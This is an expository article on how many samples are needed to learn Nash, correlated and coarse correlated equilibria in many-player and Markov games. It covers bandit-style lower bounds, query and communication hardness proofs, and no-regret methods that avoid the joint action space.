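# Sample-complexity lower bounds for learning equilibria in large and many-player games

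## What it means to learn an equilibrium from samples

In a game, each player's result depends on what the others do. An equilibrium is a way of playing from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Given a complete description of a game, finding an equilibrium is a computational problem. Often nobody has such a description, and a learner must find out how the game works by playing it, querying a simulator, or reading records of other people's play. The sample complexity is the number of observations the learner needs to find an equilibrium to a stated accuracy with high probability. Theorems, mostly from the last two decades, bound this number for different kinds of games and equilibria.

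Much of the recent work comes from multi-agent reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn by trial and error alongside one another. Such programs have approached or exceeded human performance in Go, poker, Stratego and Diplomacy, but the theory of how much data they need has lagged. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, write that these data requirements were poorly understood until fairly recently even for two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss.

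### Three kinds of game

In a normal-form game, each player simultaneously chooses one action, and the combination of choices (the joint action) determines everyone's payoff. For example, two drivers reach a crossing together, and each can wait or go. The table lists driver 1's payoff first.

| | Driver 2 waits | Driver 2 goes |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver 1 waits** | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.4, 1 |
| **Driver 1 goes** | 1, 0.4 | 0, 0 |

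In a game with m players and n actions each, every player's payoff table has n^m cells, so sampling every joint action quickly becomes infeasible as m grows.

A Markov game, a model introduced by Lloyd Shapley in 1953, adds time and a changing state. At each of H steps, the players see the current state, one of S possible states, and act simultaneously. The state and their joint action determine the rewards and the probabilities of the next state. For example, two players could play ten rounds of rock-paper-scissors to move a ball along a track of five squares. The winner of a round usually moves the ball one square towards the loser's end, but sometimes the ball stays where it is. The rewards at each step depend on the ball's position. Here S = 5, H = 10 and there are nine joint actions, so a learner might want to know about 5 × 10 × 9 = 450 combinations of state, step and joint action.

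A normal-form game is a Markov game with a single state and a single step. Conversely, as Foster, Golowich and Kakade (2023) point out in *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games*, a Markov game can be treated as one huge normal-form game whose actions are complete plans of play. In the ball game, each player has 3^50 plans, about 7 × 10²³, even if a plan depends only on the square and the step number.

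An extensive-form game is a tree of moves in which players may not see everything that has happened. In a small poker game, for example, the deck holds a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each ante a coin and receive one card, then take turns to bet, call or fold. A player who holds the queen cannot tell whether the opponent has the jack or the king, so those two positions form one information set, and the player must use the same strategy in both. Markov games also unfold over time, but Song, Mei and Bai (2022), in *When Can We Learn General-Sum Markov Games*, warn that the two frameworks are different and that their theorems about Markov games neither imply nor follow from the known ones about extensive-form games.

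### Equilibria and the gap

Write π for the policies of all the players together, π₋ᵢ for everyone's except player i's, and Vᵢ(π) for the total payoff that player i can expect when all follow π. Now let player i alone switch to some other policy π′ᵢ. The gap of π is the most that any single player could gain in this way:

gap(π) = maxᵢ [ max over π′ᵢ of Vᵢ(π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(π) ]

A Nash equilibrium is a product policy, in which the players randomise independently, with a gap of zero. An ε-Nash equilibrium is a product policy with a gap of at most ε. If a game can start in several states, Chen and colleagues use the starting state with the largest gap.

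The crossing has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one driver goes and the other waits. In the third, each goes with probability 1/3 and expects a payoff of about 0.67. If each driver instead tosses a fair coin, each expects 0.55 but could expect 0.6 by always waiting, so this pair of strategies is a 0.05-equilibrium.

Robert Aumann proposed a wider notion in 1974. Let some device, a traffic light say, draw a joint action from a distribution that everybody knows, and tell each player only their own part of it. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium (CE) if no player gains by disobeying after hearing the recommendation. Formally, let φ be a rule of the form "when told to do a, do φ(a) instead", and write φ∘π for play in which player i applies φ and the rest obey. Then π is an ε-CE if

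maxᵢ max over φ of [ Vᵢ(φ∘π) − Vᵢ(π) ] ≤ ε

In the Markov-game version that Song and colleagues use, φ may also depend on the state, the step and the whole history so far. At the crossing, suppose the light chooses with equal probability between "both wait", "only driver 1 goes" and "only driver 2 goes". When a driver hears "wait", the other is equally likely to go or wait, so waiting gives 0.6 on average and going gives 0.5. A driver who hears "go" knows the other is waiting, so going gives 1 and waiting gives 0.8. Neither driver gains by disobeying, and each averages about 0.73, which is more than they get from the independent mixture.

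A coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) asks for less. The players must only have no reason to walk away before they hear the recommendation. Its formula is the gap above, with the difference that π may now be any joint distribution. Rock-paper-scissors shows how much weaker this is. An umpire picks one of the three moves at random and recommends it to both players, so that every round is a tie. Someone who decides beforehand to ignore the umpire and always play paper faces an opponent who plays each move a third of the time, and gains nothing. Someone who first hears "rock" knows that the opponent is about to play rock, and paper wins. So the umpire's scheme is a CCE and not a CE. (With only two actions per player the two notions coincide, since a blanket switch to "go" changes anything only when the recommendation was "wait".)

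Every Nash equilibrium is a CE, because when players randomise independently, a player learns nothing about the others' actions from their own recommendation. Every CE is a CCE, because "always do b" is one of the rules φ. So any lower bound on the samples needed to learn a CCE also applies to CE and Nash equilibria, and an algorithm that learns a Nash equilibrium also learns a CE and a CCE.

In two-player zero-sum games, one can also evaluate a single player's strategy by its exploitability, which is how much more a best-responding opponent gains against it than at equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, if a win is worth 1, always playing rock has exploitability 1 and choosing uniformly at random has exploitability 0.

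### Four ways of getting data

Theorems about learning differ in what they let the learner do, and a "sample" is a different thing in each case.

With payoff queries, the learner chooses a joint action and receives every player's payoff for it, and each query counts as one sample. Lower bounds in this setting often assume exact answers, which makes them stronger because they also apply when answers are noisy. A learner with exact answers could add the noise itself, so it never needs more queries than a learner with noisy answers.

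A generative model is a simulator for games with states. The learner chooses a state, a step and a joint action, and receives one sample, a random draw of the next state. Chen and colleagues explain that this removes the need to explore. In the ball game, the learner can place the ball on the last square at step nine without first winning the rounds that would take it there. Drawing once for every combination of state, step and joint action takes 450 samples.

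In online learning, the learner must collect its samples by playing the game. It starts each episode at the beginning, sees the resulting states and rewards, and can study a rarely reached state only by finding a way of playing that leads to it. Song and colleagues, like most who work on this setting, count one episode of H steps as one sample.

In the offline setting, the learner receives a fixed dataset of games that others have played and cannot collect more. One sample is one recorded step or one recorded episode, depending on the paper. If nobody in the dataset played scissors on the last square, the learner cannot tell from the data what that move would lead to.

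Comparing bounds requires converting them to the same units. An episode contains H steps, so a bound of H⁵ episodes is a bound of H⁶ steps of play. A learner with a generative model can simulate an episode with H draws, so a proof that a task needs N draws is also a proof that it needs at least N/H episodes online. A task that needs few draws from a simulator may still need many episodes online, because the online learner may have trouble reaching the states that matter.

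### Upper bounds, lower bounds and computing time

An upper bound on sample complexity is a proof that a given number of samples is enough for a particular algorithm. A lower bound is a proof that every algorithm needs at least a given number of samples on some game in a stated class. O(·) denotes an upper bound and Ω(·) a lower bound, up to constant factors, and a tilde on top means that the notation also hides logarithmic factors.

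When the upper and lower bounds match, the sample complexity is known up to constant and logarithmic factors. This is the case for two-player zero-sum Markov games with a generative model. Chen and colleagues present an algorithm that finds an ε-Nash equilibrium from about H⁴·S·A/ε² draws, ignoring logarithms, where A is the larger of the players' action counts. They also construct a family of games and show that any algorithm using fewer than a small constant times that many draws has, on some game in the family, at least a one-in-four chance of returning a policy whose gap exceeds ε.

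A lower bound can only show that every algorithm needs many samples on some game, because an algorithm that always outputs the equilibrium of one particular game needs no samples on that game. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) gives the simplest form of this example, an algorithm that always chooses option 1 and is perfect whenever option 1 is best. A lower bound therefore has to cover a family of games that look alike, and a learner may still do well on many games outside the family, or even on most of them.

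Sample bounds also ignore computing time, and a problem that needs few samples can still take a very long time to solve. Finding a close approximation to a Nash equilibrium of a two-player general-sum game is PPAD-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem in PPAD, a class of search problems whose hardest members are widely believed to have no polynomial-time algorithm. This is true even when every payoff is known, so more data would not make the problem easier.

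Foster and colleagues observe that a game with a small, fixed number of players has only polynomially many parameters, which a learner can estimate from samples by standard methods. The hard part is computing an equilibrium from the estimates, although this is easy in two-player zero-sum games and for CCE in general-sum games. Their lower bound for games with many players is instead on the number of samples, and it holds however much computing power the learner has.

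### Telling coins apart

Many lower bounds for games are proved by a construction that reduces the problem to telling a fair coin from a biased one. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability either 1/2 or 1/2 + ε, and we must decide which after n flips. The natural rule is to count heads. The share of heads has a standard deviation of about 1/(2√n), so we can tell the two cases apart once this is well below ε, which takes on the order of 1/ε² flips.

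Could a cleverer rule manage with fewer flips? The standard proof that it could not uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how different two distributions P and Q are:

KL(P, Q) = Σₓ P(x) ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

For one flip, the divergence between the fair coin and the biased one is −½ ln(1 − 4ε²), which for small ε is about 2ε². Divergences of independent flips add, so n flips give about 2nε². Pinsker's inequality then limits how differently the two coins can behave. For any event E whatever,

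2·(P(E) − Q(E))² ≤ KL(P, Q), and so |P(E) − Q(E)| ≤ ε√n, approximately.

Let E be the event that the rule answers "biased". If a rule is right 99 per cent of the time with either coin, the probability of E must differ by at least 0.98 between them, which requires n ≥ 0.96/ε², or about 380 flips when ε = 0.05. This bound holds for every rule, because the argument doesn't depend on what the rule is. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* makes the same argument with heads probabilities 1/2 and (1 + ε)/2, and shows that more than 1/(4ε²) flips are needed. The constant 0.96 is somewhat loose. By the normal approximation, counting heads takes about 2,200 flips to be right 99 per cent of the time when ε = 0.05. But the growth with 1/ε² is exact, so halving the bias quadruples the number of flips needed.

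In a harder version of the problem, there are A coins, all fair except one, and the learner must find the unfair one. This is a version of the multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines, in which the learner repeatedly chooses one of A "arms", sees a random reward, and at the end must name the best arm. The learner can use the results of all earlier flips to decide which coin to flip next.

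When every coin is fair, a learner with T flips to spread over A coins flips some of them at most about T/A times. If one of these coins is replaced with the biased one without the learner knowing, the only evidence of the change is in about T/A flips of that coin. Unless T/A is at least on the order of 1/ε², the learner will behave much as it did when all the coins were fair. T must therefore be at least on the order of A/ε².

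The argument must also account for a learner that starts flipping the exchanged coin more often as soon as it shows a few extra heads. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* does this by cutting off the record of that coin after 24T/A flips and showing that the learner is unlikely to reach the cut-off, whether the coin is fair or biased. It follows that if T is below a small constant times A/ε², then for at least a third of the coins the learner has less than a 3/4 chance of naming that coin when it is the biased one.

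Take A = 10 and ε = 0.05, so that A/ε² = 4,000. Flip each coin 400 times. The share of heads then has a standard deviation of 0.025, the biased coin's expected lead is two standard deviations, and choosing the coin with the most heads picks it out about two times in three (again by the normal approximation). How much of this could a better method save? A proof in *PAC Reinforcement Learning with Rich Observations* (2016) bounds the chance of success of any method, averaged over which coin is the biased one, by

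1/A + ½·√( −ln(1 − 4ε²) · T/A )

With these numbers the bound does not reach 2/3 until T is about 1,280, so the number of flips needed to be right two times in three is between 1,280 and 4,000. The theorem as stated there gives a much smaller figure, A/(70ε²), or 57 flips in this example, because the same constant has to work for every A ≥ 2.

Higher confidence requires more flips, but the number grows only logarithmically as the allowed probability of error shrinks. To be right 99 per cent of the time, equal flipping needs around 19,000 flips. *Action Elimination and Stopping Conditions for the Multi-Armed Bandit* (Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour, 2006) shows that a number of trials proportional to (A/ε²)·log(1/δ) is enough to find, among A arms, one within ε of the best with probability 1 − δ. *The Sample Complexity of Exploration in the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis,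 2004) proves a matching lower bound that holds for any way of choosing the trials.

The worst case is when all the inferior arms are only slightly worse than the best. When some are much worse, a learner can drop them early, and the number of samples needed falls to roughly the sum of 1/Δ² over the inferior arms, where Δ is each arm's gap from the best.

The bandit becomes a two-player game if player 1's actions are the A coins and player 2's choice affects nothing. Suppose the biased coin is better by 3ε. Then a policy for player 1 that loses at most ε must put at least two thirds of its weight on that coin. An algorithm that returns an ε-equilibrium has therefore identified the biased coin, which takes on the order of A/ε² samples. *Near-Optimal Pure Exploration in Matrix Games* (2023) studies two-player zero-sum games with noisy payoffs, where both players' choices matter, as a direct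 generalisation of the bandit. It achieves the best possible sample count, up to logarithmic factors, for finding an equilibrium in which neither player randomises.

Other constructions have far more coins than actions. *PAC Reinforcement Learning with Rich Observations* gives one in which a single player chooses one of A actions at each of H steps. One secret sequence of actions keeps the player on a good path, and any mistake takes it off that path permanently, but the player sees the same thing either way. The only reward is a coin flip at the end, which lands heads with probability 1/2 + ε after the secret sequence and 1/2 after any other. Since the player learns nothing along the way, each of the A^H sequences is a separate coin, and finding the right one takes on the order of A^H/ε² episodes. With two actions and twenty steps, that means 1,048,576 coins and, at ε = 0.05, about 400 million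 episodes up to constants. If the player could see immediately that it had left the good path, it could find the right action one step at a time and learn the whole sequence within forty episodes.

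## Why Nash equilibria need exponentially many samples as players are added

### Estimating the whole game

The most direct way to learn an equilibrium is to estimate the whole game from samples and then solve the estimate as if it were the true game. Reinforcement learning researchers call this plug-in method model-based. Chen and colleagues report that for a single agent, such methods reach the best possible sample count with a simulator, in online play, and with a fixed dataset. The method is the same with several players, but there is much more to estimate.

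Suppose the learner knows the rewards of a Markov game, each between 0 and 1, and has a generative model. It draws N next states for every combination of state, step and joint action, and uses the observed frequencies as its transition probabilities. It then works backwards from the last step, where each state is a normal-form game with known payoffs. The learner computes a Nash equilibrium of each of these games and records each player's expected payoff. At the step before, each player's payoff from a joint action is their immediate reward plus the average of their recorded payoffs over the estimated next states, which again gives a normal-form game in every state. Repeating this back to step 1 gives an exact Nash equilibrium of the estimated game.

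How large must N be? A player's future earnings lie between 0 and H, so an average over N draws misses the true average by something of order H/√N. Over H steps these errors add up to at most about H²/√N, and N ≈ H⁴/ε² brings the total down to ε. This is too pessimistic by a factor of H. The error at a step depends on how much a player's future earnings vary with the next state, and over a whole episode these variances sum to about H² at most, where the cruder count allowed H² at every step. The total error is then about √(H³/N), so N ≈ H³/ε² is enough when ε is small. There are S·H·∏Aᵢ combinations, where ∏Aᵢ is the product of the players' action counts, and so the method needs about

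S · H⁴ · ∏Aᵢ / ε² draws, ignoring logarithms.

The number of draws per combination barely depends on the number of players, so nearly all the growth comes from the product of the players' action counts. This exponential growth is called the curse of multiagents. Ten players with five actions each have only 50 actions between them, but 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 joint actions at every state and step. On a track of five squares and ten steps, like that of the ball game, this makes 488,281,250 combinations. If the learner accepts a gap of 1, a tenth of the most that anyone can earn in an episode, it needs about 1,000 draws for each combination, or about 490 billion in all. An eleventh player would raise the total to 2.4 trillion.

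Online algorithms that use the same method also need a number of samples that grows with ∏Aᵢ, the product of the players' action counts. Song and colleagues quote a rate of H⁴·S²·∏Aᵢ/ε² episodes for the CCE version of a 2021 online algorithm. Other algorithms learn a CCE with a number of samples that doesn't grow with this product, so the growth in that case comes from the method. For Nash equilibria, no method can avoid needing exponentially many samples as players are added.

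### Lower bounds on payoff queries

It isn't obvious that finding an equilibrium should take exponentially many samples, because an equilibrium is far smaller than the payoff table and can be checked with far fewer samples. In the ten-player game, a product policy for one state and step is a list of 50 probabilities, while the payoff table has millions of cells. Goldberg and Katzman (2021), in *Lower Bounds for the Query Complexity of Equilibria in Lipschitz Games*, note that if no player randomises, checking a candidate takes at most one payoff query for each action of each player, which here means 50 queries. If players do randomise, the learner can sample the others' actions and average the payoffs, and the number of queries is still polynomial in the number of players.

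Researchers proved the exponential lower bound in stages. Sergiu Hart and Noam Nisan (2013) proved it for deterministic algorithms. Babichenko (2013), in *Query Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibria*, extended it to randomised algorithms, but only for a restricted kind of approximation. Xi Chen, Yu Cheng and Bo Tang nearly removed the restriction, and Rubinstein (2016), in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, removed it completely. In the table, m is the number of players, payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and payoff queries return exact answers.

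| Result | Algorithms covered | Goal | Queries needed in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hart and Nisan | deterministic | ε-correlated equilibrium, and so also ε-Nash, for ε below 1/2 | exponential in m |
| Babichenko | randomised | ε-well-supported Nash equilibrium, two actions each, ε ≈ 7 × 10⁻⁸ | 2^Ω(m) |
| Babichenko | randomised | ε-Nash equilibrium, two actions each, ε = 1/m | 2^Ω(m) |
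| Chen, Cheng and Tang | randomised | ε-Nash equilibrium for some constant ε | 2^Ω(m/log m) |
| Rubinstein | randomised | two actions each, all but a share δ of the players within ε of their best reply, for some constants ε and δ | 2^Ω(m) |

An adversary who knows a deterministic algorithm can work out which cells of the payoff table it will query and put anything in the others. Goldberg and Katzman use this idea to give a simple proof of the Hart–Nisan bound. To any deterministic algorithm that makes fewer than exponentially many queries, their games look like pairs of players at matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. The games' real equilibria are far from those of matching pennies. An algorithm that chooses its queries at random avoids this problem and can find an approximate correlated equilibrium after querying a tiny fraction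 of the table. The Hart–Nisan theorem therefore left open whether randomised algorithms could also find Nash equilibria with few queries.

Babichenko showed that it does not, but mainly for well-supported equilibria, which are harder to reach. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, a player may sometimes choose a terrible action, as long as the average loss is at most ε. In an ε-well-supported equilibrium, every action a player uses must be within ε of the best reply. At the crossing, suppose driver 2 always goes and driver 1 goes 5 per cent of the time. Going gives driver 1 a payoff 0.4 lower than waiting, so the average loss is 0.02 and the pair of strategies is a 0.02-Nash equilibrium. The pair is well supported only for ε of 0.4 or more.

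The hardness of well-supported equilibria carries over to ordinary ones only when the accuracy demanded grows with the number of players, m, which is why the result for ordinary equilibria stops at ε = 1/m. With 1,000 players, the theorem would concern equilibria from which nobody can gain more than 0.001. The limit comes from how a learner can turn an ε²/(16m)-Nash equilibrium into an ε-well-supported one, by moving the probability that each player gives to bad actions to a good one. Each player moves at most ε/(4m), so all the opponents together change a player's payoffs by less than ε/4, and the good actions stay good. If the amount each player moved did not shrink with m, the combined effect on payoffs could be large.

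Chen, Cheng and Tang proved a lower bound for constant ε, but its exponent is of order m/log m rather than m, where m is the number of players. For 1,000 players, m/log m is about 100 (with logarithms to base 2), so their bound grows like a constant power of 2¹⁰⁰ rather than of 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Rubinstein removed the logarithm and showed that the bound holds even if a constant fraction of the players may play arbitrarily badly. The exponent cannot improve by more than a constant factor, because a game with two actions per player has only 2^m joint actions and a learner could query them all. Song and colleagues note that the bound also applies to Markov games, because they include normal-form games.

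Suppose a learner can make richer queries, naming a probability distribution over joint actions and receiving the average payoffs. If the answers are exact, one query is enough to learn the entire game. When all payoffs are 0 or 1, the learner gives the j-th joint action a weight proportional to 2^j, and the binary digits of the answer (suitably scaled) are the payoffs. Babichenko gives this example, then proves that the learner needs δ²·2^Ω(m) queries when answers are accurate only to within δ. A learner that estimates averages by sampling gets only approximate answers.

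The constants in these theorems are poor. For m players with 3,609 actions each and ε = 5 × 10⁻⁸, Babichenko proves a lower bound of 16·2^(m/6)/m⁴ queries. This bound exceeds one query at about 150 players, reaches 2.2 million at 300, and is about 10²⁰ at 600. The version for two actions per player grows only like 2^(m/22170), and exceeds one query only when there are more than half a million players. Rubinstein proves that suitable constants exist without giving values. At ε = 1/2, polynomially many queries are enough, and Babichenko left the range in between as an open problem. These results show how the number of queries must grow when m is large and ε is small enough, but they give no useful figure for ten players and ε = 0.05.

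### A path, a function and a game

Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, so in a hard family of games the equilibria must be hard to find. The proofs therefore start with the end of a path, which also always exists and can be very hard to find.

The corners of a d-dimensional cube are the strings of d bits, and two corners are neighbours if they differ in one bit. A path starts at a known corner and moves from neighbour to neighbour without visiting any corner twice. The learner can query any corner to find out whether the path passes through it and, if so, which corners come just before and after it. The learner must find the path's last corner. For this to take many queries, the path must be long, because the learner can follow it from the start, and it must fill only a tiny part of the cube, because the learner can also try to jump ahead by guessing corners.

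Babichenko, adapting an argument of Hart and Nisan, uses a random walk of 2^(d/3) steps. With d = 150, that is about 10¹⁵ steps on a cube with about 10⁴⁵ corners, and a blind guess lands on the path with a probability of less than 2 in 10³⁰. Knowing the early part of the path doesn't help with guessing the later part, because after d² steps the walk is almost equally likely to be at any corner. The proof can therefore give the learner the next d² corners of the path after every query. With 2^(d/3)/d⁴ queries, the learner can't find the end of the path without hitting a corner further ahead than that, and the chance of even one such hit is at most about 2^(−d/3).

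Random walks cross themselves, mostly in small loops such as a step forward and a step back, so the proof cuts the loops out. Since the walk has about 2^(2d/3) pairs of steps and the cube has 2^d corners, the walk is very unlikely to return to a corner long after leaving it. With probability at least 1 − 2·2^(−d/3), no loop is longer than d² steps, so the path is still long enough after the cuts.

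The next step turns the path into a continuous function. By Brouwer's theorem, every continuous function f from a solid cube to itself has a fixed point, a point x with f(x) = x. In 1989, Michael Hirsch, Christos Papadimitriou and Stephen Vavasis published a construction of a function whose fixed points all lie at the end of a given path. The solid cube contains a small cell for each corner of the path's cube. In cells off the path, the displacement f(x) − x points in a fixed default direction. In cells on the path, it points along the path towards the next cell, and it reaches zero only in the last cell.

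Babichenko needs three properties of this function. Moving x by a small distance moves f(x) by at most 79 times as much. Outside the last cell, f changes at least one coordinate of x by 1/88 or more, so anyone who finds a point where f changes every coordinate by less than 1/88 has found the end of the path. Within a cell, f depends only on whether the path passes through it and on the cells before and after, which is what one query about the path reveals. Finding an approximate fixed point therefore takes at least as many evaluations of f as finding the end takes queries.

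The last step is to build a game whose equilibria are the fixed points of f. Babichenko took this game from a blog post by the game theorist Eran Shmaya. It has two groups of d players, and each player chooses a number between 0 and 1 from a fine grid. The first group's numbers form a list a, and the second group's form a list b. Player i in the first group earns −(aᵢ − bᵢ)², and player i in the second earns −(bᵢ − fᵢ(a))², so the first group tries to match b and the second tries to match f(a). For example, with one player in each group and f(x) = 0.9 − x/2, if the first player chooses 0.5, the second wants to choose 0.65. The first then wants to switch to 0.65, which makes the second want 0.575, and so on. Both are satisfied only when a = b = 0.6, the fixed point of f.

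The players could also randomise, so the proof has to rule out equilibria that have nothing to do with f. The squared payoffs take care of this. If bᵢ is random, the expected payoff of the player who copies it is

−(aᵢ − mean of bᵢ)² − variance of bᵢ,

and this player controls only the first term. The best reply is the grid point nearest the mean. In a well-supported equilibrium with a small enough ε, everyone keeps to the two grid points on either side of the mean they are trying to match, so that a, b and f(a) nearly coincide. A payoff query in this game reveals nothing about f beyond its value at a single point. The chain is complete, and learning an equilibrium of a game with 2d players takes at least as many queries as finding the end of a path in d dimensions.

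The odd constants come from the grid. Locating a fixed point to within 1/88 when f can stretch distances by a factor of 79 takes a grid of 3,608 steps, and so 3,609 actions. A player who chooses a point two steps from the right one, instead of one next to it, loses only about 6 × 10⁻⁸ in payoff, and ε has to be smaller than that. For the theorem with two actions each, each player on the grid is replaced by a group of 3,695 players. Each member is assigned one grid point and chooses to point up or down, and the group's number is the lowest place where two neighbours point at each other. Each dimension of the path then takes 7,390 players, which is why the exponent is so small.

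Rubinstein changes how the path sits inside the cube. In the 1989 construction, neighbouring corners differ in one bit, so in many places the wind blows along only one or a few of the d coordinates. A strategy profile there could leave almost all players content and still be far from the end of the path. Rubinstein therefore encodes each corner with an error-correcting code, as a longer bit string that differs from every other codeword in a constant fraction of positions. Every stretch of the path now changes a constant fraction of the coordinates, and the wind, averaged over all coordinates, is strong everywhere except at the end. Any profile far from the end leaves a constant fraction of the players with something to gain, so a learner that meets even the weak goal in the last row of the table has found the end of the path. The codewords are only a constant factor longer, so the number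 of players stays proportional to d.

This argument relies on a path with no short description. A random path with 2^(d/3) corners takes exponentially many bits to write down, and so does a game built on it. Paul Goldberg and Aaron Roth proved, in a theorem Babichenko cites, that polynomially many queries are enough when a game has a short description, though their algorithm may need exponential computing time.

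### When players know their own payoffs

The payoff-query model fits some real learners poorly. A firm may know exactly what it would earn in any situation and lack only knowledge of its competitors' payoffs. Babichenko and Rubinstein (2016), in *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria*, raise this objection to the query bounds and measure communication instead of queries. Each player knows their own payoff table and can compute without limit, and complexity is the number of bits the players send to one another.

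Hart and Yishay Mansour had already proved in 2010 that finding an exact Nash equilibrium takes exponentially many bits of communication. But an exact equilibrium can take very long to write down, and their bound is only polynomial in the length of that description. Approximate equilibria have short descriptions and are easy to check, since each player can use their own payoff table to see whether they would want to deviate from a proposed equilibrium. Any exponential communication requirement would therefore have to come from finding one.

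Babichenko and Rubinstein prove that the communication needed to find an approximate equilibrium grows exponentially with the number of players, m. They divide the players, who have two actions each, between two people, Alice and Bob. Alice knows all her players' payoffs, and Bob knows all of his. This setting needs no more communication than one in which each player knows only their own payoffs, so a lower bound for it applies to separate players too. For some constant ε > 0, Alice and Bob must exchange at least 2^(εm) bits to find strategies under which all but a fraction ε of the players are within ε of their best reply. The bound holds even if they may randomise and sometimes fail.

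The proof splits the path between Alice and Bob so that neither can see it alone. For each fact about a corner, such as whether the path passes through it, Alice holds a very long list of bits and Bob holds a position in that list. The fact is the bit at that position, which Bob can learn by sending Alice the position and getting the bit back. A general theorem about such splittings shows that no conversation uses substantially less communication than asking for the facts one by one. The remaining difficulty is to keep the game's payoffs from revealing the path, since Alice's payoffs may depend only on her lists and Bob's only on his positions. Babichenko and Rubinstein solve this by making the exchange part of the game. Bob earns more if he correctly names the corner near Alice's chosen point and his positions for it, and Alice earns more if she correctly names the bits at those positions.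 At an approximate equilibrium both do this correctly almost all the time, and Bob can then work out f from what Alice has announced.

In 2004, Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm pointed out that a lower bound on communication also limits how quickly uncoupled procedures can learn. A learning procedure is uncoupled if each player's choices depend only on that player's own payoffs and on everyone's past actions. Most familiar ways of learning by repeated play are uncoupled, including regret-based methods. In each round of a game with m players and two actions each, the players reveal only their actions, which takes m bits. If an uncoupled procedure reached an approximate equilibrium within T rounds, Alice and Bob could simulate it and find the equilibrium with mT bits. Since finding one takes at least 2^(εm) bits, T must be at least 2^(εm)/m. *Near-Optimal Communication Lower Bounds for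 Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Göös and Rubinstein, 2018) explains that the link also holds in the other direction, so the communication cost equals the number of rounds that the best uncoupled procedure needs, up to a logarithmic factor.

Babichenko had earlier obtained a similar bound from payoff queries. If a learning rule needs k new payoffs each round to determine every player's next move, it takes 2^Ω(m)/k rounds to reach a well-supported equilibrium. For most rules in the literature, k is at most the number of players times the number of actions. A single distribution over games is hard for every such rule. The communication bound also covers rules that use each player's full payoff table every round.

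Some uncoupled procedures reach approximate Nash equilibria by exhaustive search. A player who notices that they could do better switches to a random strategy, and this continues until nobody wants to switch. In large games this takes exponentially long, and the theorem rules out any uncoupled procedure that is fast in every game. Players could escape the bound by telling each other their payoffs, but each payoff table has 2^m entries. The bound is a serious problem for theorists who see Nash equilibrium as a prediction of how people will behave. Babichenko and Rubinstein quote the computer scientist Kamal Jain: "If your laptop can't find it, then neither can the market." This argument is strongest for games without special structure, because the theorem is about the worst case. A market whose participants affect each other in simple ways may be nothing like the hidden-path games in the proof.

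### Two players

With two players, the number of queries needed is not exponential. If each player has A actions, a learner can learn the whole game by querying all A² cells of the table. John Fearnley and Rahul Savani had shown that deterministic algorithms need a number of queries proportional to A². Göös and Rubinstein prove that for some constant ε, even if the players randomise and know their own payoffs, they must exchange A^(2−o(1)) bits to find an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium, where o(1) goes to zero as A grows. This improves on the A^ε bound of Babichenko and Rubinstein and almost matches the obvious solution, in which one player sends the other an entire payoff table. By comparison, about A queries are enough to find a CCE.

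So with two players, too, learning a Nash equilibrium takes close to as many samples as there are joint actions, but there are few enough joint actions to search. Two players with 1,000 actions each have a million joint actions, and twenty players with two actions each have about as many. Doubling each player's actions in the two-player game raises the count to four million, while doubling the number of players from twenty to forty raises it to about a trillion.

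Computing an equilibrium stays hard even when the whole payoff table is known, and Rubinstein's main theorem extends this from close approximations to coarser ones. Under a strengthened form of the belief that PPAD contains hard problems, the theorem shows that for some constant ε, finding an ε-Nash equilibrium takes time roughly A^(log A). The bound is nearly tight, because an algorithm that Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta published in 2003 takes about that long.

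Two-player zero-sum games are easier in both respects. If each player independently plays their own part of a CCE, the result is a Nash equilibrium, so any efficient method for learning a CCE also learns a Nash equilibrium. This fits the rate in Chen and colleagues, which grows with A rather than A².

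## How learning correlated equilibria avoids the joint action space

A learner can avoid needing exponentially many samples by aiming for a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which the players may coordinate their random choices. This works because each player then has little to learn.

### Each player's own actions

In a normal-form game with ten players and five actions each, a player's payoff table has 9,765,625 cells. But to choose well against what the other nine are doing, the player needs only the average payoff of each of their own five actions. They can estimate these averages by trying the actions and recording the results, without seeing what anyone else did. The averages keep changing, though, because the other players are learning too.

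Algorithms for the adversarial bandit problem can handle this. The problem is like that of the A coins, except that the arms' payoffs may change arbitrarily from round to round. The learner's regret after T rounds is how much more it would have earned by playing the best single arm in every round. A standard algorithm, Exp3, keeps an estimated total loss for each arm. After each round, it divides the observed loss by the probability with which it chose that arm, and adds the result to the arm's total. If an arm always has a loss of 0.6 and the learner chooses it a fifth of the time, the total rises by 3 in one round out of five, which averages 0.6 a round. The totals are therefore right on average, although the learner sees only one arm's loss in each round. Exp3 then chooses each arm with a probability that falls exponentially with the arm's total. Its regret is at most about √(A·T), ignoring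 logarithms, however the payoffs change.

Now suppose that every player of a normal-form game runs such an algorithm for T rounds, and write aᵗ for the joint action in round t. Let an umpire pick one of the T rounds at random and recommend the joint action that the players chose in it. If player i ignores the umpire and always plays b, the average gain is

(1/T) · Σₜ [ uᵢ(b, a₋ᵢᵗ) − uᵢ(aᵗ) ],

where uᵢ is player i's payoff. This is at most player i's regret divided by T. The umpire's scheme is therefore a CCE with a gap of at most about √(A/T), where A is now the largest number of actions that any player has, and about A/ε² rounds bring the gap down to ε. Each round gives every player a sample, so extra players add only a logarithmic factor. With ten players, five actions each and ε = 0.05, this comes to about 2,000 rounds, up to constants and logarithms.

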